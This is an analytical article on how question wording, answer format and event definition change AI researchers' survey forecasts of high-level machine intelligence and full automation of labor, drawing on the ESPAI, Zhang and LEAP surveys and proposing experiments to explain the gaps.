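# How survey design changes AI experts' forecasts of transformative AI

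## What the surveys ask and how a forecast is made from the answers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks researchers who publish at the main AI conferences to forecast when machines will match or exceed human performance. AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

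In the survey, the event about tasks is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the event about occupations is called full automation of labor (FAOL). Their dates are 69 years apart, although the events look nearly the same, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. The organisers assigned the questions at random within one pool of respondents, so the two dates did not come from different kinds of researcher. In that pool, 1,714 respondents gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

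### A forecast of timing is a curve

A forecast of when something will happen gives a probability for every future year. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative distribution, F(t), which is the probability that the event has happened by year t. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The median year is the year the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a researcher gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2100. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability this person assigns to each period: 40% for 2032 to 2047, 40% for 2047 to 2100, and 10% for later or never. A colleague who answers 2044, 2047 and 2050 for the same three probabilities has the same median year but is almost certain that transformative AI won't arrive before the 2040s. The first researcher thinks there is a real chance of it in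 the early 2030s and a real chance that nobody now working will live to see it.

The published HLMI curve from 2023 resembles the wide forecast far more than the narrow one. It reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date alone doesn't show that the forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within four years of autumn 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also read 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110 off the curve. The FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 80% only in 2843.

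A median year also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. When Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, the middle half of the individual forecasts for 2048 ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. With disagreement this wide, the average can be 50% for a year even if hardly anyone gave that year 50%, and a reader can't tell from the average whether most respondents are uncertain or are split into two confident groups.

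### The main surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, two of which consisted of people who had attended conferences the pair had organised or hosted. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the first ESPAI round, which asked about a stricter version of Müller and Bostrom's event. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed a new sample in 2019 and went back to the people who had answered in 2016. The ESPAI rounds of 2022 and 2023 kept nearly all the 2016 questions, and in 2023 the organisers widened the invitation from two publication venues to six. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys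 that track the beliefs of experts and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Event | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | HLMI (all tasks); FAOL (all occupations) | 2061; 2136 |
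| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524, of whom 289 gave usable forecasts of this event | Machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | standing panel | 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this wave and the first | Most panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050, provided it happens before 2100 |

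The 2022 invitation figure is an estimate based on the 738 replies and the 17% response rate. The calendar years for 2016 come from the later ESPAI paper. The original paper gave the forecasts as 45 and 122 years from the time of the survey. Results of the 2024 round were not yet out when the survey's lead author wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

The 2050 date in the last row applies only if the panel comes to agree on this before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional probability of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). An unconditional LEAP date, comparable to those in the other rows, would therefore fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

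The people surveyed, the event they forecast and the method of calculation all changed between rows of the table, and only the ESPAI rows share a wording. The shift in the last column from 2040 to about 2060, then back towards 2050, is therefore not a reliable record of how expert opinion changed.

### From the invitation to the published number

Organisers start with a sampling frame, the list of people to invite. The ESPAI organisers invited everyone who had published at the chosen venues in the preceding year and whose email address they could find, except in 2022, when they invited a random half of these people. Müller and Bostrom wrote to conference participants, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Most people invited don't answer (the response rate was 15% in ESPAI 2023 and 31% in Müller and Bostrom's poll), and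 those who do may hold different views from those who don't. Groups can also reply at different rates, which changes the balance between them. Attendees of two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence received a fifth of Müller and Bostrom's invitations but supplied 72 of the 170 replies.

The surveys also define the event being forecast differently. Both ESPAI questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive when hardly any employers were using it. Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than every task. LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work. A system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP panelists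 were also forecasting what most of their fellow panelists would one day agree on, which adds a human judgment to the technical threshold. Other things being equal, a more demanding definition should be met later, as Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 about their own definition, which was more demanding than the one they had adapted.

Organisers can ask about the same event in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents see 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in a number of years for each. In the fixed-years form, they see a set of years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI) and fill in a probability for each. Both forms give three points on the respondent's probability curve, and someone with a settled curve in mind could answer both consistently. ESPAI's organisers randomly assign half the respondents to each form and keep each person on the same form throughout. The fixed-years form has produced later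 dates in every round from 2016 to 2023.

What the organisers now hold is a table of triples, and a good deal happens to it before a date comes out. For ESPAI 2023 the analysts removed replies in which the probability fell as the years went on, and chose a number to stand for "never". They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. Then they averaged the heights of all the curves year by year:

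F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline forecast is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the years respondents gave for 50%, without using curves, and got 2040. The mean of those years was later, at 2081, because a few respondents named very distant dates and nobody could name one in the past.

Finally, the people who publish a forecast choose which number to print, and readers choose which one to repeat. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported an HLMI or FAOL date, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Definitions can also be misreported. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording explicitly excludes.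 The people who run a survey can make reporting mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report and the announcement *Introducing LEAP* after a reader traced an error to a question that asked for a prediction about other people's judgments.

### Why a result may change with the design

When two survey designs give different dates, respondents may have had different events in mind. In that case both dates can be sound, because they answer different questions. "Most professions" is an easier target than "every task", so a careful forecaster should give it an earlier date. A question is harder to interpret when its wording covers several events. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, and whether they were asking about most professions or the professions in which most people work. AI Impacts checks for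 such confusion before a survey by having test respondents say aloud what they take each question to mean.

Respondents may also have no settled belief to report. Someone who has rarely thought about the year 2060 has to make up a probability on the spot, and the numbers in the question are among the few cues available. The two answer forms are the cleanest test of this, because the event is the same in both and respondents are randomly assigned to one. A consistent difference between the two halves is therefore a framing effect, a change in answers caused by something that should make no logical difference. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged forecasts. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", but argues for combining the answers anyway because a usable result requires it.

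The analysis may also have affected the forecast. This is the easiest of the three possibilities to check, since anyone with the data can change the calculation while keeping the answers the same. When Zhang and colleagues reworked the 2016 answers with a different rule for combining the curves, the HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2058. Adamczewski's preferred treatment of the 2023 answers, which pools tasks with occupations and uses the median curve instead of the mean, gives 2073, which matches neither of the original headline dates.

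These distinctions narrow down the possible explanations for the 69-year gap. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the groups could differ only by chance, and chance does not explain a gap this large in three separate rounds. The gap also appears in the raw replies, so the analysis did not create it. Among people given fixed probabilities, the median reply for the 50% point was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. Among those given fixed years, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The remaining explanations are that the questions describe different events, that respondents' beliefs are unstable, or both. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap.

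### What "robust" and "decision-relevant" mean

An estimate is *robust* if it stays about the same when the organisers change something that should not matter, such as the answer form, the order of the questions, the averaging rule or the choice between two equally qualified groups of respondents. It is a bad sign if the date also stays the same when organisers ask about a harder event. How much movement is tolerable depends on the use, but in a forecast reaching four decades ahead, a shift of three years is small and one of 69 years is large.

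Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, so the direction of change was the same for both questions even though the dates differed. Sarma and colleagues also find, across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, that the shift towards earlier dates is a robust signal, while the exact years remain highly sensitive to definition and method.

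Robust forecasts can still be inaccurate, because forecasters can all err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the preceding 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters had predicted even slower progress.

An estimate is *decision-relevant* if a plausible change in it would lead somebody to act differently, and if it concerns the event, period and conditions on which that person's choice depends. An agency that plans retraining for displaced workers needs to know when employers will adopt the machines, which can be inferred only indirectly from a feasibility date. An office that writes emergency plans may care more about the year by which an event has a 10% chance of happening than about the median year. Sarma and colleagues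 also want forecasters to say how the dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can conclude little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Most of the surveys in the table do not try to meet this requirement.

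## Asking for a probability by a given year or a year for a given probability

In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form, respondents say when they think an event will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. In the fixed-years form, they say how likely the event is by three set dates. For single tasks, occupations and FAOL, those dates are 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the last date is 40 years ahead instead of 50. Grace and colleagues attribute this difference to a mistake in an earlier round, and they kept the 40-year date so that answers from different rounds would stay comparable.

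The organisers keep each person on one form because switching between forms might confuse people. With random assignment and several hundred respondents on each form, chance alone is unlikely to produce a big difference between the groups.

### Why the two forms should agree

Both forms elicit points on the cumulative curve F(t), with t now counted in years from the survey. In the fixed-years form, respondents give the probability at three dates, which for HLMI are F(10), F(20) and F(40). In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until the curve reaches a given probability, which is the inverse function at three values, F⁻¹(0.1), F⁻¹(0.5) and F⁻¹(0.9). Someone who thinks F(20) = 0.3 also thinks F⁻¹(0.3) = 20, so all six points should lie on a single rising curve.

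No ESPAI respondent answers on both forms, so the check has to compare groups. Medians make this possible without any curve fitting. Suppose half the people on the fixed-probabilities form put the even chance of HLMI 20 years away or sooner. Each of them ought to think HLMI at least 50% likely by year 20. Because the assignment was random, about half the people on the fixed-years form ought to think so too, and their median answer for year 20 should be about 50%. In general:

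median of F(t) ≥ p exactly when median of F⁻¹(p) ≤ t

### The gap in ESPAI

The 2023 medians for HLMI fail this test. The median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years on the fixed-probabilities form, but the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30% on the fixed-years form.

The other raw medians, which Adamczewski published, show the same pattern. The median forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years on the fixed-probabilities form and within 10 years on the fixed-years form. It gave a 50% chance within 20 and 40 years respectively, so the fixed-years answer was twice as far away at both points. The 90% point is harder to compare because the fixed-years form stops at 40 years, when the median was still 50%. The fixed-probabilities median for 90% was 50 years. For the forms to agree there, the fixed-years median would have to rise from 50% to 90% in one decade, after taking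 two decades to rise from 30% to 50%.

The gap also appears among more sceptical respondents. On the fixed-probabilities form, 15% of people said HLMI would take 20 years or more to become 10% likely. On the fixed-years form, the most sceptical 15% gave it a 10% chance or less after 40 years. The number of years again doubles, so the effect doesn't come from a few odd replies near the middle.

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them separately for each form. The average probability of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years when the survey fixed the probabilities and after 34 years when it fixed the years. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057, and the published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The answer form doesn't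 explain that move, because both rounds used both forms and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

For FAOL, the gap is smaller at the one point where the medians can be compared directly. The median forecast reaches a 10% chance after 40 years with fixed probabilities and after 50 years with fixed years. The gap is much larger for retail salespeople. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% chance in 2043 or earlier. For 2073, the median fixed-years answer was 90%, but more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90% sooner.

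Grace and colleagues had already found this effect in the 2016 round, in every prediction question they asked and in their pilot studies. They also regressed the logarithm of each person's median HLMI forecast on the question form, controlling for region, seniority and other characteristics. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form was −0.34, which means forecasts were about 29% shorter (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). They knew of no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged over both.

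Zhang and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.57 for the fixed-probabilities framing in their 2019 survey. They describe this as timelines 57% shorter, but e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the forecasts were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also ask anyone citing the regression to mention that none of its significant results would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This would be weak evidence on its own, but it carries more weight because the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys found a difference in the same direction.

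Zhang and colleagues surveyed some respondents to the 2016 survey again, and 49 of them answered the same form both times. Among the 27 people given fixed probabilities, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. Among the 22 given fixed years, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. A statistical test detected a change in the fixed-years group (p = 0.03) but not in the fixed-probabilities group (p = 0.86). Both groups are small, but someone using only the fixed-years form would have reported that researchers were becoming more sceptical.

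The effect doesn't depend on whether respondents are AI experts. While preparing the 2016 survey, the organisers tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. According to AI Impacts' undated page *Chance date bias*, both these workers and the AI experts consistently gave later forecasts when the question fixed the years. With fixed years, the probability also rose a little more slowly over time. AI Impacts called the evidence "modest" and had not seen the bias outside its own work.

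### Where the gap closes or reverses

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues ran a similar comparison in May 2024 and got a different result (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when there would be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that perceives and feels from a single point of view. The AI researchers had published in the same six venues and the same year as the people invited to ESPAI 2023. Each respondent saw either the three usual probabilities or the fixed dates 2024, 2034 and 2100.

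| Event and respondents | Fixed probabilities: median date for 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: median probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, ESPAI 2023 | 5, 20 and 50 years ahead | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL, ESPAI 2023 | 40, 70 and 100 years ahead | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |
| Subjective experience, AI researchers | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
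| Subjective experience, US public | 2030, 2050 and 2075 | 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034, 60% by 2100 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the question forms (p = 0.88). The raw medians suggest that the forms still had some effect, though a different one from that in ESPAI. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 18% for 2034, whereas researchers with fixed years gave 25% and the public gave 30%. The fixed-years forecasts were therefore slightly earlier in the near term. By 2100 they were later, with researchers giving 70% under fixed years and 90% under fixed probabilities. The fixed-years curve is flatter and crosses the fixed-probabilities curve, while in ESPAI it lies below that curve wherever the HLMI medians allow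 a comparison.

Part of the difference in 2100 comes from the question's design. Respondents on the fixed-probabilities form could not choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. On a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Someone with that view would give at most a 75% chance by any year, so they have no year to give for 90%. Respondents still had to enter a year, and the median answer was 2075.

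A second exception is in the tables at the back of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Besides HLMI, the 2016 and 2019 surveys asked about narrow milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. The fixed-probabilities form was the same in both years, but the fixed dates changed from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016 to 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019. Comparing the two surveys can therefore show how the gap changes when the dates are nearer.

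One can compare the two forms by taking the year in which the median fixed-probabilities respondent reached 50% for a milestone and checking whether the median fixed-years respondent had reached 50% by then, drawing straight lines between the offered dates. In 2016 the fixed-years forecast was later for 15 of 20 milestones. In 2019 it was earlier for about two thirds of the milestones whose dates fell within the ten years offered. For laundry, the 2016 respondents reached 50% after 5.5 years on the fixed-probabilities form and after 9 or 10 years on the fixed-years form. In 2019 the answers were 10 years and 5 years, respectively.

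These comparisons are rough because most of the medians come from only 10 to 29 people. The wording also changed, from when a milestone would be feasible to when someone would achieve it and make it public. But the new wording applied to both forms of the question, so it doesn't explain why the gap between them reversed. In the same 2019 survey, the HLMI question still asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and its fixed-years forecasts were still later than its fixed-probability forecasts.

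### Possible explanations

Zhang and colleagues left the cause of the effect to future research, and nobody has yet run an experiment designed to find it, but existing results rule out some simple explanations.

Respondents may anchor on the years offered, treating them as a hint about when the event could plausibly happen. Someone with no firm view on when robots will fold laundry might see 10, 20 and 50 years, conclude that the problem is hard, and spread the probability over that range. If so, fixed-years forecasts should be later when the years offered are later than respondents would have said unprompted, and earlier when the years offered are sooner.

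The milestone forecasts fit this well, including the reversal in 2019. So do the forecasts for retail salespeople, whose job most respondents given the other form of the question expected machines to be able to do before the second of the three dates.

Anchoring alone does not explain the FAOL forecasts. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of FAOL 70 years away, beyond the last date on the fixed-years form, so anchoring should have made the fixed-years forecasts earlier. They were later. The HLMI forecasts are also hard to explain by anchoring alone. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years, which was the middle date on the fixed-years form. Respondents who took the form's dates as a guide might have answered near 50% for that date, but the median was 30%. I think anchoring is probably real, but something else also pushes the fixed-years answers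 later for these two large events.

Answers may be pulled towards middling or round probabilities, since people who are unsure often give answers closer to 50%. On the fixed-years form, this would raise low probabilities and lower high ones, giving a flatter curve that crosses the fixed-probabilities curve near its middle. Dreksler and colleagues found something close to this pattern. The explanation doesn't fit the HLMI results, where the fixed-years answers were lower in the early years as well as the later ones, and where the curves differ most clearly at 50%, the point where such a pull should have no effect.

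Rounding could work in the opposite direction at the low end, if people write 0% when they mean 2%. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%. But such rounding can't turn a 50% into a 30%.

Research on interval estimates gives another reason to expect a flatter fixed-years curve. In these experiments, people typically give a range that they are, say, 80% sure contains some quantity, such as the year of an invention. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that the ranges were much too narrow and that the size of the error depended heavily on how the experimenter asked for them. People are far more overconfident when they produce a range for a stated probability than when they judge the probability of a stated range. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, suggest that this happens because people think of a few examples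 and treat them as typical. A few examples usually vary too little, so a range based on them is too narrow. The share of examples that falls inside a range someone else has chosen is a much less biased estimate of the probability.

Asking for the year at a fixed probability resembles asking someone to produce a range, since the 10% and 90% years are the two ends of an 80% interval. Asking for the probability by a fixed year resembles asking someone to judge a range they are given. By analogy, fixed probabilities should produce AI forecast curves that are too steep, with too narrow an interval between the 10% and 90% dates. Most of the error should appear as a 90% date that is too early, because an open-ended date can't fall before the present but has no limit in the other direction, which leaves little room for error at the near end.

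This may well explain some of the difference in the far future, but not the 10% dates for HLMI. A narrower interval would make the 10% date later on the fixed-probabilities form, but in 2023 it was earlier, at 5 years compared with 10 on the fixed-years form.

Respondents may be reluctant to name distant dates because "300 years" feels like a more extravagant answer than "5%". The fixed-probabilities form also implies that the event will become 90% likely at some point. Both effects would make that form's forecasts earlier, especially at 90% and for events that people consider remote or doubtful.

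The FAOL answers give some support for this. ESPAI accepted "never" as an answer, and for 2023 the analysts recorded it as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of FAOL was about 1 million years, so at most about 1% of respondents can have typed "never". Yet "never" is the right answer for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that full automation won't happen, which doesn't seem an eccentric opinion. People apparently hesitate to reject a question's premise unless the form shows them how. But 15% of respondents answered 500 years or more, so the reluctance is far from universal.

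Reluctance to write large numbers of years also can't explain the gap for events that everybody expects soon. In 2016, the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave AI a 90% chance of being able to win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it a 70% chance within 10 years. Nobody would hesitate to write "10 years", but the fixed-years answers still implied a later date.

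Some respondents may not realize that the question asks for a cumulative probability. The probability for year 20 should include the chance that the event happens in the first 10 years, but they may give only the chance that it happens between years 10 and 20. Their answers for the later dates will then be too low, which makes the forecast look later than they intended.

Some people clearly do misread the question. In 2023 the analysts removed 555 answers with falling probabilities, which came from 206 people. If nearly all of these people were on the fixed-years form, as seems likely, they were roughly one in seven of those who got that form. The analysts also removed 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to exactly 100%, where the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These filters still miss some misreadings. If someone answers 10%, 15% and 25%, meaning the probabilities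 for three successive periods, the numbers rise, so the answer is kept and averaged as if it were cumulative.

However, confusion should not affect the answer for the first date on the form, because the chance of the event happening in that first period is the same as the chance of it having happened by then. For HLMI the first date was 10 years, and the median answer was 10%. The group asked for years reached 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20, which implies about 23% at 10 years. The first answer was less than half of that, and confusion can't explain the difference. Confusion would also have made forecasts for the 2019 milestones later on the fixed-years form, but most were earlier.

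No single explanation fits all of these comparisons. Anchoring best explains the milestone results, and the premise built into the fixed-probabilities form is the most promising explanation for HLMI and FAOL. Even together, they do not easily explain Dreksler and colleagues' results. Many of their respondents doubted that AI would ever have subjective experience, yet the fixed-years answers for 2034 were no lower than the fixed-probabilities answers implied. The fixed-years form asked about the present first, which may have let respondents express their doubts before they considered future dates, but this has not been tested.

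### An experiment that could separate them

The most informative change would be to vary the dates while keeping one of them constant. Organisers could randomly give fixed-years respondents one of three sets: 5, 10 and 20 years; 10, 20 and 40 years; or 20, 40 and 80 years. Every respondent would then give a probability for year 20, but it would be the last date for some, the middle one for others and the first for the rest. A person with a settled belief would give the same answer in each position. The explanations differ in what they predict:

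| Explanation | Year 20 as the last date | Year 20 as the first date |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the years offered | Higher probability | Lower probability |
| Confusion over cumulative probability | Lower probability | Higher probability |
| Pull towards 50% | No change | No change |
| Reluctance to name distant dates | No change | No change |

Anchoring and confusion should have opposite effects here, a contrast that existing surveys lack. ESPAI 2023 had 1,714 usable HLMI answers, so a survey of the same size could put about 285 people in each of the three fixed-years groups and still give half the sample the fixed-probabilities form. If both effects were present, they might partly cancel out, so organisers could also show some respondents their answers as a rising curve, with a sentence explaining that each probability includes the earlier years. Any change this caused would measure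 the confusion.

Surveyors could test whether respondents are reluctant to name distant dates by splitting the fixed-probabilities half. Some respondents would get the usual blank box, and others would also get two options to tick, "more than 200 years" and "never reaches this probability". If the blank box discourages people from naming distant dates, the options should make the forecasts later, especially at 90%, and bring them closer to the fixed-years answers. If the 10% and 50% dates don't change, reluctance doesn't explain why respondents forecast HLMI twice as soon when given fixed probabilities.

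A different experiment would give each person both forms, in random order, and then show them all six answers on one graph. If the points didn't lie on a single rising curve, the respondent would see the conflict and could change any of the answers. ESPAI's existing data don't allow this check because each person answered only one form. In the new experiment, researchers could still compare groups cleanly using the first form each person completed, though a wish to look consistent might affect answers on the second.

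If most respondents resolved the conflict by keeping their fixed-years answers and changing the others, that would suggest the fixed-probabilities form had led them to give answers they didn't believe on reflection. If they chose answers between the two, it would seem more likely that they had no settled belief to report. A few recorded interviews would help distinguish a considered revision from a quick tidying of the graph. Neither result would show which form is more accurate, because that can only be checked once forecasts have come due.

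## Defining the event: all tasks, all occupations or most work

Asking about all occupations (full automation of labor) instead of all tasks (HLMI) made the 2023 forecast 69 years later, even though, on a literal reading of the two definitions, full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. Changing the answer form moved the HLMI forecast by 17 years.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task | Every occupation |
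| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| State of the machines | They can do it | Someone could build machines that do it |
| Exemption | Anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury | The same |
| Adoption by employers | Not required | Not required |
| Assumption about science | It continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
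| Questions just before | None about occupations | Four named occupations, then one the respondent expects to be among the last |
| Dates on the fixed-years form | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years |

### Why FAOL should not come later

Suppose machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and take any occupation, such as surgery. If surgery counts as one long and complicated task, machines can do it. If it is a bundle of smaller tasks, machines can do each of them. Either way surgery is fully automatable, and the same argument works for every other job. The reverse doesn't hold, because people do many things that nobody employs them to do. FAOL should therefore arrive at the same time as HLMI or earlier, so for every year t:

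F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t)

The organisers call an occupation a task in their definition of FAOL, which requires that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task". Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, originally meant "task" to be broad enough to cover a whole occupation, according to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the LessWrong forum by a former AI Impacts employee. In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues write a little more cautiously that achieving HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that FAOL is close.

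The caution has some basis. A lawyer drafts clauses and looks up cases, but also decides which to do next and notices when the plan is failing. If that coordinating work counts as a task, the argument holds. But if a respondent thinks of a task as a small, well-specified piece of work, machines could do every task and still be unable to do the job. Cost raises a similar problem, since machines might do each piece cheaply but be expensive to combine.

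### The gap in three rounds

| Round | 10% chance: HLMI, FAOL | 50% chance: HLMI, FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025, 2036 | 2061, 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029, 2050 | 2060, 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027, 2037 | 2047, 2116 | 69 years |

(For the 2016 FAOL date, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text but 2138 in a table.)

The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts is much smaller in years at 10% probability than at 50%, but about the same in proportion. Counting from 2023, FAOL reached a 10% chance after 14 years and HLMI after 4, a ratio of 3.5. They reached a 50% chance after 93 and 24 years, a ratio of 3.9. Respondents seem to have put FAOL proportionally later across the whole forecast, including the early years.

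The raw 2023 answers show the same thing without any fitted curves. On the fixed-years form, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% in the HLMI group and 2% in the FAOL group. In the FAOL group, 85% of respondents gave 30% or less, while half of the HLMI group gave 30% or more. The median FAOL respondent gave 10% for 50 years ahead, the same probability that the median HLMI respondent gave for 10 years ahead. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a proportionally larger gap at 20 years, with medians of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

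The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Respondents on the fixed-years form gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, and their median probability of FAOL by then was only 10%, so for most of them the 50% date comes from extending a curve well past their answers. The fixed-probabilities medians of 20 and 70 years, which differ by 50 years, don't depend on this extrapolation.

Respondents educated in different regions also put FAOL much later than HLMI, though they disagreed strongly about dates. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2016 who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away, while those who had studied in North America gave 74 and 169 years.

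ESPAI also has a third measure of human-level performance, in which people report how far their own area of AI has come since they entered it. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years in 2023, close to the direct HLMI forecast and much earlier than the one for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date because, as Grace and colleagues point out, no particular share of research areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything.

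### The science instruction and the last date

Random assignment shows that the two sets of questions produce different forecasts. It can't show which part of the questions is responsible, because each respondent got either the whole HLMI set or the whole FAOL set.

The different last dates, 40 and 50 years, can't be the main cause of the gap, because they appear only on the fixed-years form and the gap is just as clear among people who were given no dates.

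The instruction about science deserves more attention, because it changes the meaning of the question. HLMI respondents were to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, while FAOL respondents were free to allow for a war or a collapse. Suppose both groups had the same event in mind, and that a disruption would rule it out for at least 20 years. If d is the chance of such a disruption, then:

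P(FAOL within 20 years) = (1 − d) × P(HLMI within 20 years)

Putting in the 2023 medians gives 0.02 = (1 − d) × 0.30, so d is about 93%. The 2016 medians give 99.9%. It is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher is so sure of a catastrophe, and other answers in the same set of questions suggest otherwise. Without any instruction about science, the median fixed-years respondent in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years. This makes the explanation look strained but doesn't disprove it, because a disruption could come after machines could do sales jobs but before they could do everything else.

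*high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reaches the same view for different reasons. Its author notes that COVID did not set AI back by decades, and doubts that most respondents read the wording closely enough for the missing instruction to matter.

### Thinking about the last job

The questions that come before FAOL are a better candidate. Respondents first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to go, and forecast that too. Only after this do they reach the question about all occupations. AI Impacts published the raw medians for each step in 2016:

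| Event | Years to a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 20 years (fixed years) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% |
| The respondent's own choice of a late occupation | 100 | 0% |

The medians in the last two rows are almost the same. Respondents seem to have estimated when the hardest job could be automated and then given roughly that date for all jobs. This is a sensible way to answer, since all jobs are automatable only once the last one is. Taken literally, the medians are slightly inconsistent, because the date for all occupations comes before the date for one of them.

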